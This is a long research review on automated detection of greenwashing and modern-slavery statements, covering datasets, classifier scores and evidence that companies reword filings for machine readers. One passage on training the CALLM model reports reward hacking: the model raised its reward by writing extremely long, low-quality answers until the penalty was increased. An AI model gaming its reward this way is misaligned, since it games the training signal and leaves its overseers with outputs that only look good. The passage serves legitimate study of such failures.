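A rating can stand in for performance only if it reflects what companies do. From 2010 to 2018, 147 US mutual funds that presented themselves as ESG investments held companies with higher average ESG scores than those held by other funds from the same financial institutions. These companies were also more likely to disclose carbon emissions voluntarily, but they broke labour and environmental laws more often, paid more in fines, and emitted more carbon, both in total and relative to revenue.

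Fund holdings are an indirect test, because managers choose companies partly for their financial prospects. Some managers may also use ESG information to protect returns, not because they care about good conduct. Enforcement records are also incomplete, since they include only violations that the authorities found. But direct analysis of the scores supported the same conclusion. The scores rose with news coverage and with the amount that companies disclosed, and had no clear relationship with what the disclosures contained.

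In research surveyed by Calamai and colleagues, companies that wrote more about ESG or used more complex language in their sustainability reports tended to have higher ratings. One classifier used linguistic style to separate companies rated as good performers from those rated as bad ones, with an F1 score of 95.7%. Perhaps better companies have more to report and need more complex language to report it. Calamai and colleagues also suggest that analysts may instead reward companies for communicating.

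Evidence from actual violations makes the first explanation harder to accept. Gorovaia and Makrominas found that environmental violators published longer, more positive and less readable reports than companies with clean records, and wrote more about the environment. Length and complexity were associated with good ratings in some studies and with violations in this one, though the studies used different samples and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other. Still, a detector trained to match ESG ratings could learn to favour a style common among violators.

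Rating agencies also often disagree about the same company, so a label can depend on which agency supplied it. Some research has found that agencies disagree less about companies that publish voluntary ESG reports. Other research has found that they disagree more about companies that disclose more, perhaps because they have more material to interpret in different ways. Even if disclosure did bring agencies into agreement, they could all be wrong if they relied on the same misleading report.

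A rating that rewards the quantity of disclosure would cause DeepGreen to make errors in both directions. A polluter that publishes a lot could earn an above-average environmental score and avoid being flagged. A cleaner company with a short, concrete report could have a high keyword score and a low rating, and DeepGreen would flag it as a greenwasher. How often this happens depends on how Huazheng calculates its scores, which the evidence from American funds cannot show.

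### Labels that tie claims to actions

*Towards Robust ESG Analysis Against Greenwashing Risks* (Ong, Mao and colleagues, 2025) introduces *A3CG*, a dataset with a more modest aim, built from 1,679 sustainability reports by companies listed in Singapore. Annotators identified what each statement was about, such as cutting carbon emissions, and labelled the company's action on it as "implemented", "planning" or "indeterminate". The "indeterminate" label covers vague and evasive language. Unlike ClimateBERT's commitment label, these labels distinguish the cement maker's completed switch to biomass from its target for 2040.

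The dataset contains 2,004 statements with 2,723 pairs of topic and action, of which 1,459 are labelled implemented, 379 planned and 885 indeterminate. The annotation was unusually careful. Five annotators, all doctoral or postdoctoral researchers in sustainability, practised until they labelled at least 95% of trial statements correctly. Every three days, three verifiers checked a fifth of each annotator's work, and the annotator had to redo it if more than 5% was wrong.

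This care makes the labels more consistent, but they are still based on the text. If the cement maker falsely writes that it has converted its kilns, the correct label is "implemented". Ong and colleagues say they did not design the dataset to detect greenwashing definitively, and it is more reasonable to treat it as a way to find claims that someone should check.

Their main experiment tested whether models could handle topics missing from their training data, which a useful model must do because a company can change which parts of its record it writes about. The researchers sorted the statements into ten categories, such as waste management and cybersecurity, and left three or four categories out of training in each of three splits. A model had to get both the topic and the action right. The table shows F1 scores averaged across the splits.

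| Model | Familiar categories | New categories |
|---|---|---|
| CONTRASTE, trained on the labels | 67.5% | 46.3% |
| T5, trained on the labels | 64.9% | 41.1% |
| GRACE, trained on the labels | 62.0% | 47.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a few examples | 43.0% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o, a few examples | 39.4% | 40.4% |

The trained models lost between 14 and 24 points on new categories, mostly because they failed to detect relevant topics. They could miss even an obvious one, such as "carbon emissions", if emissions had not been among the training categories. A company that moved its vague claims to a topic outside those categories might therefore get a cleaner result only because the model missed them.

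The two LLMs each scored about the same on both sets, as expected, since they hadn't been trained on the familiar categories either. They date from 2024, so their low scores are weak evidence about current models. The drop in the trained models' scores is more informative because it shows how much of their performance came from patterns specific to the training topics.

Braun, Ong and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the drop in scores on new categories in *Enhancing Language Models for Robust Greenwashing Detection*. Before the usual training, they trained models to give similar internal representations to statements with the same topic and action, and to treat the three action labels as steps on a scale. For T5, this raised the average score on new categories from 44.7% to 49.0%, but narrowed the gap between familiar and new categories only from 19.9 to 18.6 points.

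The paper also reports that larger models improved on familiar categories without getting worse on new ones, but in its own results, LLaMA-3-8B fell from 41.8% to 41.1% on new categories and Mistral-7B fell from 42.9% to 40.0%.

Braun and colleagues describe the scale from "indeterminate" to "implemented" as "progressively stronger evidential grounding", but the evidence is the company's own sentence. A model that learns this scale well will rate a false report of a completed project as better grounded than an honest plan. The experiment with new categories cannot reveal this problem, because all the labels come from reading statements in the same way.

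### Verdicts from regulators, courts and journalists

Calamai and colleagues recommend building a dataset from the judgements of third parties, including regulators, courts and investigative journalists, so that researchers don't have to make the accusations themselves. They also suggest narrower definitions of greenwashing, tied where possible to the text of a regulation, and systems that break the decision into steps a person can check.

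Regulators already examine large numbers of green claims. The survey cites an Australian review that found misleading environmental claims at 57% of 247 businesses and an international one that found them on 40% of about 500 websites. Reviews like these are quicker and less thorough than court cases, but their judgements come from someone other than the company or the researcher.

A small dataset of third-party verdicts does exist. In *EmeraldMind*, Kaoukis, Koufopoulos and colleagues (2025) describe GreenClaims, a set of 91 claims checked against news reports and regulatory records. They trace it to a master's thesis by Fornasiero (2024), *Exploring the effectiveness of Large Language Models in greenwashing detection*. Calamai and colleagues' finding is therefore best understood as the absence of a large dataset, as they say in their conclusion.

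Kaoukis and colleagues could use only the 51 claims that had matching ESG reports, and 24 of those were greenwashing. Their system searches the reports for relevant evidence, and an LLM then gives a verdict or abstains. The best version gave 39 verdicts, of which 36 were correct. If abstentions count as failures, its accuracy was 71%, with a margin of error of roughly 12 points.

The evidence in this system comes from the companies' own ESG reports. The system can expose a company that advertises a 30% cut in emissions but gives a smaller one in its ESG report. If the company uses the same false figure in both its advertising and its report, the report will appear to confirm the claim.

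The study also shows that it is hard to test a detector on well-known cases. Given a few worked examples but no access to the reports, the LLM gave verdicts on 16 of the 51 claims and got all 16 right. It may have recognised cases from news coverage in its training data, or the wording of the claims may have revealed the answer. Either way, a detector that is accurate on published verdicts might be less accurate on a company that nobody has investigated.

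To get more data, Kaoukis and colleagues had an LLM write 620 claims based on news articles, some truthful and some misleading, and then label them. The articles supply outside facts, an advantage over the formula used by Capetz and colleagues. But the companies never made these claims, and the accuracy of the labels depends on how well the model read the articles. A detector might also learn to recognise how this model writes when asked to mislead.

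Accusations of greenwashing are easier to collect than verdicts, and some datasets rely on them. Eckberg, Dorfleitner and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset of “Determinants and forecasting of corporate greenwashing behavior”*, list accusations against large European companies from 2011 to 2023. They gathered the accusations by hand from the media and social media, and people rated the severity of each one. The dataset probably covers a far longer period and a far wider range of companies than any single regulator's caseload. However, an accusation can be wrong, and famous companies probably attract more of them, so a model trained on this list would partly learn which companies campaigners and journalists pay attention to.

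There still appears to be no large public dataset of verified greenwashing cases in 2026, although regulators and courts continue to produce material for one. *Volvic found liable for misleading environmental claims*, a news page from the law firm Peters & Peters, mentions a court case that the Australian competition regulator has brought against the restaurant chain Grill'd over a tree-planting promotion. That case could provide a label once the court decides it, but for now it is another accusation. Regulators' publications don't always contain verdicts either. *Pulse Report Environmental Claims in Ads*, from the UK's Advertising Standards Authority, examines green claims in online advertisements from late 2025 but does not assess whether the advertisements followed the regulator's rules.

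According to Peters & Peters, the ASA published several rulings in June 2026 on environmental claims that its own AI system had flagged for human review. These rulings contain verdicts reached by people, so they would make much better labels than a formula or an ESG rating. But they cover only advertisements that the system flagged, so a detector trained on them would see few examples of the misleading claims that the system tends to miss.

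## Classifiers for modern slavery statements

Researchers who tried to detect greenwashing had to invent their own labels, partly because people disagree about what greenwashing is. For modern slavery, they can base labels on legal reporting requirements. The term covers forced labour, debt bondage and other exploitation that people cannot refuse or leave because of threats, violence or deception. Several countries require large companies to publish a statement about it every year, and their laws list topics for the statement to cover. A group at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and the Queensland University of Technology turned the Australian list into detailed sentence-labelling rules that exclude vague claims.

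### Duties to report and duties to prevent

The UK's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 was the first national law of this kind. Companies must post a board-approved statement online, but the law only suggests what it should contain. Australia's Act of 2018 was the first to make the contents mandatory. An organisation with annual revenue above A$100 million must identify itself, describe its structure, operations and supply chains, and set out its risks of modern slavery. It must also explain what it is doing about those risks, how it assesses whether those actions work, and how it consulted the companies it owns or controls. *AIMSCheck* (Bora, Arodi and colleagues, 2025) compares the three laws and reports that Canada's requires much the same information, apart from the consultation. Companies there must also report any steps they took to make up for income that vulnerable families lose when a company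 eliminates forced or child labour.

These are duties to report, so a company can fulfil them while one of its suppliers uses forced labour, or break the law despite a clean supply chain by publishing nothing. Enforcement has also been weak. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Strengthening the Modern Slavery Act 2018 (Cth)*, a 2025 consultation page, breaking the Australian law carried no penalties. Due diligence laws, such as those in France, Germany and Norway, go further by requiring companies to look for abuses and respond to them.

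In July 2026 the Australian government announced a proposed criminal offence for large companies that fail to prevent modern slavery in their supply chains. *Strengthening Australia’s legislative response to modern slavery in supply chains* (Attorney-General's Department, 2026) proposes that prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that slavery, servitude, forced labour or debt bondage had occurred and was sufficiently connected to the company. The company could defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable steps. The proposal was not yet law when consultation closed in September 2026.

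The Business Council of Australia objects that criminal penalties would put paperwork ahead of fixing the problem (Kelly, 2026, *“Red tape”: Modern Slavery Act overhaul worries industry*). Documents would still matter, because evidence that a company had followed official guidance could help show that it took reasonable steps. But a court would consider that evidence only after a prosecutor had proved that someone suffered the exploitation, and no reporting law requires such proof.

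### Eleven questions for every sentence

In *AIMS.AU*, Bora, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) introduced a dataset of 5,731 statements from Australia's public register, covering 2019 to 2023, with more than 800,000 labelled sentences. They turned the requirements of Australia's modern slavery law into eleven questions, with advice from the government team that monitors the law. Annotators read each statement in full and marked every sentence that helped answer one of the questions.

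A private annotation company did most of the labelling, using mainly university students and graduates, and took more than a year and a half. One annotator per statement handled the three easier questions, about approval, signature and the identity of the reporting organisation. For the 4,657 statements shorter than 15 pages, two annotators worked independently on the other eight questions. Experts on the research team labelled another 100 statements, half for tuning models and half for the final test.

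The guidelines include invented examples based on real statements. One question is about remediation, meaning what a company does for victims once it finds a case of modern slavery. "We established a remediation fund for affected workers and provided support services" counts as relevant, but "Remediation actions are a key priority for us" does not, whatever the surrounding text contains. The guidelines also exclude distracting sentences, such as a general commitment to integrity, and ambiguous sentences that lack necessary context.

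Annotators who followed these rules agreed much more than those who labeled climate specificity. Cohen's kappa, another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, averaged 0.74 on the eight harder questions. Of the sentences that either annotator marked, both marked 73% on average. This fell to 53% for the question about actions to reduce risk, which perhaps matters most to anyone who wants to know what a company is doing. Good agreement also did not rule out shared mistakes. In some statements, both annotators found the obvious sentences but missed much of the other relevant text.

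The standard for relevance is low in some respects. The example of a good answer about effectiveness is that all 123 employees attended five training sessions, which doesn't show whether any worker was better off. Plans count as relevant, as do completed actions. The labels also don't show whether a statement meets the reporting duty, because annotators answered "yes" to a question as soon as they found any relevant information, and there is no agreed threshold for how much the law requires.

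### Results on Australian statements

In the AIMS.au experiments, each model received one sentence, either alone or with about 100 words of surrounding text. For each question, it answered yes or no to whether the sentence was relevant. The researchers trained some models on the annotators' labels. They gave others only a written definition of what counts as relevant, with an instruction not to accept vague descriptions or corporate talk. The table shows F1 scores on the experts' test statements, averaged over the eleven questions.

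| Model | Sentence alone | With surrounding text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained on the labels | 69.4% | 72.1% |
| BERT, trained on the labels | 66.5% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4o, definition only | 53.9% | 60.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, definition only | 38.6% | 13.0% |

The paper gives GPT-4o's average for single sentences as 43.9%, but the eleven scores it lists average 53.9%. Context therefore improves GPT-4o's average by about 6 points, not 16. Both GPT models are several generations old, so current models may do better.

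Average scores also hide that the trained models are good at checking formalities but much less reliable on the more important question of what a company did. All of them scored around 90% or more on whether the board had approved the statement, but none scored above 56% on whether the company assesses the effectiveness of its actions. On actions to reduce risk, the best trained model scored 66.7%. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 48.1% on that question by marking nearly every sentence as relevant, because relevant sentences are common there.

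### Transfer to the UK and Canada

These classifiers were trained only on Australian statements. To test whether they work under other laws, *AIMSCheck* collected 50 British and 50 Canadian statements. One expert labelled them for the nine questions the three laws share. A second expert checked 140 samples and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.78.

| Model, with surrounding text | Australia | Canada | UK |
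|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained on Australian labels | 73.8% | 71.9% | 68.6% |
| BERT, trained on Australian labels | 71.9% | 70.0% | 66.9% |
| GPT-4o, a few examples | 61.7% | 61.4% | 57.3% |

Overall scores fell by only two to five points, but the losses were larger on some questions. Llama's score for describing risks fell from 73.8% in Australia to 59.6% in Canada and 62.2% in the UK.

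The stable scores across the three countries are useful to a regulator with little money for labelling, but they are little evidence that the classifiers track conduct. Bora and colleagues compared the words in the datasets, found that they barely differed, and gave this as the reason for the stable scores. If companies in all three countries describe their policies in the same language, a classifier that had learned only that language would also transfer well.

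AIMSCheck also tries to distinguish plans from completed actions, which otherwise get the same label. After the classifier marks a sentence as relevant, another step labels it "implemented", "planned" or "negative evidence", the last meaning that the company denies having done something or admits that it has not. The system detects plans partly from verb tense and phrases such as "aim to", and its average F1 score for plans was 66.8% on British statements and 57.8% on Canadian ones. A reviewer sees each sentence's status and the words that most influenced the classifier, then makes the final decision about compliance.

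### Training a model to cite the rules

In *Judging by the Rules*, Xu, Arodi and colleagues (2025) trained a model called CALLM to justify its answers, which gives a reviewer more to check than a yes or no alone. The model receives a sentence, the surrounding text and written rules for one question. It must output its reasoning, rule by rule, before answering yes or no.

During training, the model writes four answers for each example and learns to favour those with a higher reward than the others. The reward is

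R = R_format + R_tags + R_correct + R_judge,

where each part is between 0 and 1. The first two reward the right layout, R_correct is 1 if the answer matches the annotators' label, and R_judge is a score from another language model. This LLM judge assesses whether the reasoning is accurate, clear, consistent and faithful to the rules. In the paper's formula, its inputs are the rules, the reasoning and the answer, but not the company's sentence. It can therefore check that the reasoning fits the rules, but has no direct way to check that the reasoning describes the sentence fairly. R_correct supplies some of that discipline, since misreading a sentence will often lead to the wrong label.

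Xu and colleagues had to guard against reward hacking during training. In early runs, CALLM raised its reward by writing extremely long, low-quality answers, until they increased the penalty for drifting from the original model. They also balanced the training examples, because more than 99% of sentences are irrelevant to remediation and a model that always answered "no" would otherwise have received nearly all of R_correct.

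CALLM scored 63.9% on Australian statements, 62.0% on British ones and 61.7% on Canadian ones. The same underlying model without the judge's feedback scored 55.9%, 56.0% and 58.9%. Some of the gain may come from longer training, because CALLM started from that weaker model and trained for another 5,000 steps. AIMSCheck's Llama classifier, which gives no reasons, scored higher overall, at 73.8%, 68.6% and 71.9%. The test sets appear to be the same, since both papers report identical scores for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. On Australian statements, however, CALLM scored higher for actions to reduce risk, at 74.9% against 66.9%.

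The evidence that CALLM's reasons are better is mixed. The judge gave CALLM's reasoning an average of 0.74 and GPT-4o's 0.53, but CALLM had been trained to score well with this judge. Five volunteers compared the two models' answers without knowing which was which, and chose CALLM's in 200 of 270 votes. Their votes are more independent evidence, although none of them was a compliance professional and they used the same criteria as the judge. They preferred GPT-4o on remediation and signatures, where the judge scored CALLM higher.

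Even so, rules and reasons of this kind are useful. A company cannot satisfy the question about remediation just by calling it a priority, and a reviewer who doubts a verdict can check the sentence it was based on. In one earlier review, seventy interns spent more than 5,000 hours reading 1,500 Australian statements. Software that finds the relevant sentences could free much of that time for checking whether they are true.

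### Specific sentences that are false

Suppose a clothing retailer writes that independent auditors made unannounced visits to all 14 of its suppliers in one region last year. The sentence is concrete and would count as relevant even if no auditor had visited any supplier, because under the AIMS.au guidelines, annotators must never follow links or consult other documents that a statement cites. As with the A3CG labels, a classifier that reproduced the AIMS.au labels perfectly would accept the false sentence. CALLM's reasons would not reveal that the sentence is false, since they would correctly explain how it satisfies the rules.

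A true sentence can also pass while revealing little about how a company deals with forced labour. Under the remediation rules, a company can simply describe what it would do if it found a case. In an example that Xu and colleagues present as a success, CALLM and the annotators both labelled a sentence as relevant. It describes officials who investigate violations of a company's code and decide on disciplinary action, including dismissal. Neither that sentence nor the quoted text around it mentions forced labour, and many large companies could write something similar about expenses fraud.

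AIMSCheck's status labels could put an honest company at a disadvantage. In one of its examples, a company admits that it does not currently train employees on forced labour, and the system marks this as negative evidence. A company that falsely claimed to provide the training would get the label "implemented". A reviewer who knows this can treat the admission as a sign of candour, but a ranking based on counts of each label would favour the company that made the false claim.

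The reform options that Australia put out for consultation in 2025 included civil penalties for false or misleading information, according to Mondaq's *Modern slavery act reform government begins consultation*. In Kartik's model, these penalties would raise the cost of such lies, but only if someone investigated, because a false claim about a factory abroad is otherwise hard to distinguish from a true one.

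Comparing a company's statements over time can partly check whether it kept its promises. In a 2022 review of 92 companies' statements, which Bora and colleagues cite, experts found that more than half of the promises in earlier statements were unfulfilled in later ones. Only a third of the companies gave evidence of some effective action. This is good evidence that promises in these documents are unreliable, and software could apply the method to thousands of companies. But later statements are also self-reported, so a company could pass by falsely claiming to have kept its promises.

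None of the three papers tests whether inspectors, courts or journalists have found less forced labour in the supply chains of companies with better-scoring statements. Such a test would need outcome labels, which would be hard to interpret because forced labour is hidden. A company with no known cases may have escaped attention. A company that audits its suppliers thoroughly may uncover more cases than one that never looks, and also have more to write about. Better statements could therefore be associated with more known cases, even if the companies behind them were doing more to prevent abuse. A fair comparison would at least have to match companies by industry, size and sourcing countries, and separate cases that companies disclosed from those that outsiders exposed.

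Walk Free's *Worker exploitation exposé increases pressure on Australia to strengthen modern slavery laws* (2026) draws on survivors' accounts of exploitation in Australia's food industry. Researchers could compare such accounts with what the companies involved had published. If Australia creates the new offence, prosecutions would provide stronger labels, because courts would decide whether the exploitation occurred and whether the company had taken reasonable steps. There would probably be too few cases to train a classifier, but even a few dozen could help test one.

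## Companies that write their reports for machine readers

The modern slavery classifiers and the cheap talk index scored reports that companies had written before those tools existed. US financial filings offer evidence of what companies do once they know that software is reading, because investors have used software to analyse filings for years. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) found that companies with more automated readers cut back on certain negative words after researchers published a list of them. The paper also quotes Luke Ellis, chief executive of the investment company Man Group, who was open about taking coaching to avoid words and phrases that algorithms might pick up.

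### Counting machine readers

Companies listed in the United States file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which posts them online. Until mid-2017, the SEC published a log of downloads. Cao and colleagues counted an internet address as a machine if it downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in one day. They also counted web crawlers identified in the log. By this measure, machine downloads rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, and from 39% to 78% of all downloads.

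To estimate how many machine readers a company could expect, the researchers averaged the machine downloads of its filings over the previous four quarters, counting only downloads in the first week after each filing appeared. They then took the logarithm of that average.

A download doesn't prove that software analysed the text, but there is some evidence that it often did. The first profitable trade came 13 to 22 seconds sooner when expected machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, and five of the ten investors with the most machine downloads were quantitative hedge funds, which trade on the output of algorithms. However, the top 20 investors together made only about 2.5 million machine downloads from 2004 to 2016, equal to about 1.5% of the total for 2016 alone. Data vendors and academic researchers probably made many of the others, so machine downloads are a rough guide to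 how many investors' algorithms read a filing.

Companies with more machine readers also formatted their filings in ways that were easier for software to process, for example by making tables easier to separate from text. An increase of one standard deviation in machine downloads was associated with an increase of 0.24 standard deviations in machine readability, while other downloads had no clear relationship with it. This adaptation is harmless because a table that is easier to extract still contains the same figures.

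### A public list of negative words

For a long time, software measured the tone of a filing by counting its negative words. Researchers usually took these words from a general-purpose Harvard dictionary, which treats words such as "liability" as negative even though they are routine in finance. In 2011, Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list designed for financial documents, with words such as "restatement" and "misstatement". It became the standard for software that scores financial text.

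The publication gave Cao and colleagues a natural experiment, meaning an outside event that they could use in place of an experiment of their own. If companies were writing for machines, those with many machine readers should have started to avoid the words on the new list after 2011. They had no new reason to avoid the words on the Harvard list. The researchers estimated

N = β₁(M × Post) + β₂M + controls + year effects + company or industry effects,

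where N is the number of listed words per 100 words of a filing and M is the logarithm of expected machine downloads. Post is 1 for filings from 2012 on and 0 for filings up to 2010, and the analysis leaves out 2011. The coefficient β₁ shows how the relationship between machine readers and negative words changed after the list came out.

The table converts the estimates to words per 10,000. Where there are two figures, one comes from the version with industry effects and the other from the version with company effects. The last four rows use other lists that Loughran and McDonald published in the same paper.

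| Type of word | Average per 10,000 words | Change after 2011 for one standard deviation more machine downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, 2011 list | 163 | −9 to −11 |
| Negative, Harvard list | 404 | +2 to +5 |
| Litigation, such as "claimant" | 97 | −10 |
| Uncertainty, such as "approximate" | 143 | −3 to −4 |
| Weak modal, such as "could" | 52 | −5 to −6 |
| Strong modal, such as "must" | 30 | −1 |

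Negative words on the Harvard list did not decline, and they increased significantly when the analysis included company effects. Companies may therefore have replaced words on the new list with synonyms that appear only on the older Harvard list. The timing also fits this explanation, since the top and bottom thirds of filings by expected machine readership followed similar trends until 2011 and then diverged.

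These effects are small. A one-standard-deviation increase means nearly six times as many machine downloads, and most of that variation comes from growth in downloads over time. In the paper's regressions, the year and the company's characteristics explain about 92% of the variation. The remaining differences between companies are about a quarter as large. A difference of that size would correspond to two or three negative words per 10,000.

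### Lawsuits, new finance and BERT

The shift away from the listed words was 40% smaller in the industries with the highest risk of litigation than in other industries, as Kartik's model would predict, because the risk of a lawsuit makes exaggeration more costly. Companies that were about to raise a lot of outside money shifted about a third more than others, and they had more to gain from a good impression. The evidence for this difference is weak, with a p-value of 0.07 even in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction.

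The researchers then looked at whether companies had responded similarly to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT uses word order and context, so replacing a word with a synonym is less likely to change its classification of a text. ClimateBERT belongs to the same family of models, so this test is more relevant than the word-list test to the newer evaluators of sustainability reports.

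The SEC's download log had ended by then, so Cao and colleagues used two other measures of machine readership. One was the share of a company owned by investment firms that had advertised AI jobs. The other was the supply of people with information technology degrees in the states where its investors were headquartered. Companies that scored higher on either measure had a larger drop in the share of negative sentences in the section where managers discuss results.

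This evidence is weaker than that from the word list. It covers only one year after BERT's release, 2019. The version of BERT the researchers used to score the filings came out in 2020, so companies could not have tested their 2019 drafts on it, although they could have used other versions. A company can also write fewer negative sentences because it had a better year.

### What an evaluator loses

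Suppose an evaluator learned from filings before 2011 that "restatement" is a sign of trouble. If a company that has to correct its accounts now writes "revision of previously reported results", the evaluator counts one fewer warning sign. A low count of negative words, which used to suggest that little had gone wrong, can now also mean that someone edited the filing with the list in mind. This is a case of Goodhart's law. The evaluator could not have learned to account for it from the original training data, because the feedback effect is absent from training samples "by construction", as Cao and colleagues put it in slides on the study.

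The evaluator still keeps most of its information. A drop of 9 words per 10,000 is about 0.15 standard deviations. If the counts follow a bell curve, that would move a typical company's percentile for negative words from the 50th to about the 44th. The direction of the error may matter more than its size, because companies with more machine readers will look healthier than equally troubled companies with fewer.

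Cao and colleagues also found that negative words on the 2011 list predicted stock returns less well after 2011. They consider this consistent with the words becoming cheap talk, but note that trading signals often lose predictive power after publication. Investors who trade on a published signal can eliminate the profit from it even if companies don't change their wording.

Investors can check new filings against later returns to see which words still predict returns, but users of a greenwashing detector can rarely make a similar check.

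### Better wording or better news

Negative words can decline because companies have less bad news to report, and the years before 2011 include the financial crisis. To account for this, the researchers compare companies within the same year and control for profitability and sales growth. They also use the Harvard list as a check, since a general improvement in business should reduce negative words on both lists. Controlling for accounting misstatements, bankruptcies and forced departures of chief executives hardly changes the main estimates.

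The added controls do not cover restructurings, plant closures or ended contracts, although "restructuring", "closure" and "termination" were among the words that declined most. The Harvard list can't make up for this, because the comparison of individual words used only those that the Harvard list does not count as negative. If these events declined faster after the crisis at companies with many machine readers, those companies would have used fewer of the words on the 2011 list without any special editing.

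The publication date of Loughran and McDonald's paper is also an imprecise cutoff. The paper was online from 2009, so some companies could have reacted before it was published. From 2009 to 2011, the SEC phased in a requirement to file financial statements in a machine-readable format, which may have changed who downloaded filings and how they used them.

The study compares published filings, not drafts, so it cannot show that anyone removed a word because an algorithm would read it. Companies may have been writing for human analysts, who could also have learned about the list. The study also doesn't show that the new wording was misleading, since "revision" may describe a corrected figure as accurately as "restatement". But deleting a weak modal word such as "could" from a sentence about a possible loss or gain can change the claim.

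Despite these limits, the case that some companies adapted is fairly strong. Recovery from the crisis might explain the decline in words about bad events, but it would not so easily explain why the same companies also used fewer words such as "must" and "always".

### Longer sustainability reports, more vague sentences

In *What Sustainability Disclosures Actually Disclose*, Kim (2026) describes a study with four colleagues that used language models to analyse more than 15,000 sustainability documents from over 2,100 US companies, covering 1998 to 2023. The number of reports surged after 2015, and the average report became longer, less specific and less quantitative. It also contained more "fluff", their term for promotional sentences that commit the company to nothing. If companies had started writing these reports to please evaluators that reward specificity, the reports should have become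 more specific.

Newcomers with thin reports explain part of the trend. But specificity and quantitative content also declined within companies that had been reporting for years. Companies seem to have improved little with experience, making small gains in the first few years and on only a few measures.

After adopting the TCFD recommendations, companies included less fluff and more negative news in their reports. Those that adopted the SASB standards, which are aimed at investors, also wrote less fluff but gave fewer figures relative to the length of their text. These voluntary standards may not have caused the differences, because companies that adopt them may differ from others to begin with. Kim suggests that pressure quickly changes what outsiders can easily see, such as whether a company publishes a report or adopts a named standard, but does much less to improve the quality of the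 contents.

Maximilian Müller, an accounting researcher at the University of Cologne, offers a more charitable explanation in Trellis' *More fluff in sustainability reports, study finds*. As companies disclose more, they need more text to explain their methods and assumptions. Suppose a report grows from 400 sentences to 900, and the sentences with figures increase from 100 to 150. The quantitative share falls from 25% to about 17%, even though the report has 50% more sentences with figures. Kim and her colleagues also found that reports contained more data tables, so some figures may have moved from sentences into tables. Müller's explanation works less well for fluff, because companies don't need promotional sentences to explain their methods.

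Legal requirements can also increase disclosure. *To Disclose, or Not to Disclose* (Gehricke, Leippold and colleagues, 2025) found that New Zealand's mandatory climate reporting significantly increased how much companies reported. The study used a tool based on a language model to measure compliance with the disclosure rules. As with modern slavery statements, this is compliance with a duty to report.

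### Extracting figures instead of judging prose

An evaluator can look for particular facts instead of judging tone or specificity. *Assessing corporate sustainability with large language models* (Forster, Keil and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 2.9 million observations from the reports of 600 large European companies for 2014 to 2023. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters searched about 9,000 documents for 501 environmental, social and governance indicators.

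According to LMU Munich's *Sustainability reports* (2026), a press release about the study, the average number of indicators that companies disclosed rose by 52.4% over the period. In 2014, companies with low ESG ratings disclosed 39.4% fewer indicators than the top tenth, but by 2023 the gap was 6.8%. The press release treats the ratings as a measure of sustainability performance and describes performance and transparency as "converging". But low-rated companies could close this gap by publishing more. An evaluator that used the amount of disclosure to identify highly rated companies would have become much less useful by 2023, even if no company's conduct had changed.

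The study also looks at performance, using the figures that companies reported. Promotional wording has little effect on an emissions figure, which is an advantage over scoring prose, but the company still decides what the figure includes. Reported Scope 3 emissions, which come from suppliers and customers, grew more than fivefold, mainly because companies began counting more categories. A company that had counted only business travel would appear to pollute far more once it added the materials it buys, even if its actual emissions were falling.

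The same problem may have affected the link Bingler and colleagues found between vague commitments and growth in total emissions, which include Scope 3.

### When AI drafts the disclosure

Both studies' data end in 2023, and the trends they describe began long before ChatGPT, so AI drafting cannot be the main cause. More direct evidence of AI drafting comes from the risk sections of US filings, where companies describe what could harm their business, sometimes including climate change. Esade's *When AI writes risk* describes a study in which Giulia Redigolo and Niccolò Marcarini analysed more than 5 million sentences from 2019 to 2024 and found that AI-generated sentences increased by 38% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

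Sections with more AI involvement were shorter and easier to read, but more standardised, more repetitive from year to year and less specific to the company. After companies released these filings, trading volumes were lower, and prices moved less and took longer to reflect new information. Higher AI use was also associated with more trading by individual investors, who may have fewer other sources to check a polished text against. The researchers found no clear decline in how efficiently prices reflected information overall.

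The 38% figure may not be a reliable measure of AI use, because companies can hardly have used AI to write these sections before ChatGPT. If the increase is relative, a detector that flagged 100 sentences before the release flagged 138 afterwards, and most of those 138 are probably still human writing. A detector that mistakes formulaic human prose for AI writing would almost inevitably make AI writing look standardised. Companies with little new to report may also be more willing to let AI draft the section, and the market would then react weakly because there was no news. Comparing a disclosure with a controlled rewrite of it avoids both problems.

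More uniform text would be harder for an automated evaluator to assess even if every sentence were true, because it would contain fewer differences between companies. Some of this uniformity may predate AI drafting. *Discourse vs emissions* found widespread similarity in how US-listed companies write about climate, and suggests that the companies imitate one another.

Companies may also respond to AI readers by disclosing less. Bertomeu's *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* describes a model in which AI tools process disclosures well but sometimes invent information. An invented detail can mask a company's silence. Investors also discount the tools' output, so a company with mildly good news gains less by publishing it. Both effects lead companies to withhold more. An evaluator that scores only the sentences in a report will miss these omissions. A fixed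 list of expected items, such as the 501 indicators or the eleven questions for modern slavery statements, can at least show where something is missing.

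## A language model grades climate disclosures before and after rewriting

*Judging It, Washing It* (Chuang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) provides a controlled comparison, which field evidence on AI drafting lacks. A language model graded companies' answers to a climate questionnaire, rewrote 100 of them to look greener, and graded the new versions. Average scores rose modestly, but the rewritten answers became much harder to tell apart from those of companies with the highest official grade.

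### The questionnaire and the A-List

CDP, a non-profit organisation founded in 2000 as the Carbon Disclosure Project, collects companies' answers to a long environmental questionnaire every year. Answering is voluntary, and the number of companies that answered rose from 2,600 in 2018 to 23,000 in 2023. CDP grades the answers and publishes an A-List of the companies with the top grade.

The study used answers from 2022 to two questions about emissions targets and progress towards them. One question covers targets for a company's total emissions, and the other covers targets relative to the company's size. A total of 1,416 European companies answered at least one of the questions, and 147 of them, or about 10%, were on the A-List.

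Chuang and colleagues used the A-List to check whether the judge could recognise strong companies. They call it a rough proxy because CDP also grades dozens of other questions. A company with excellent emissions targets can miss the list because of weak answers elsewhere, so even a perfect judge of these two questions would not reproduce the list exactly.
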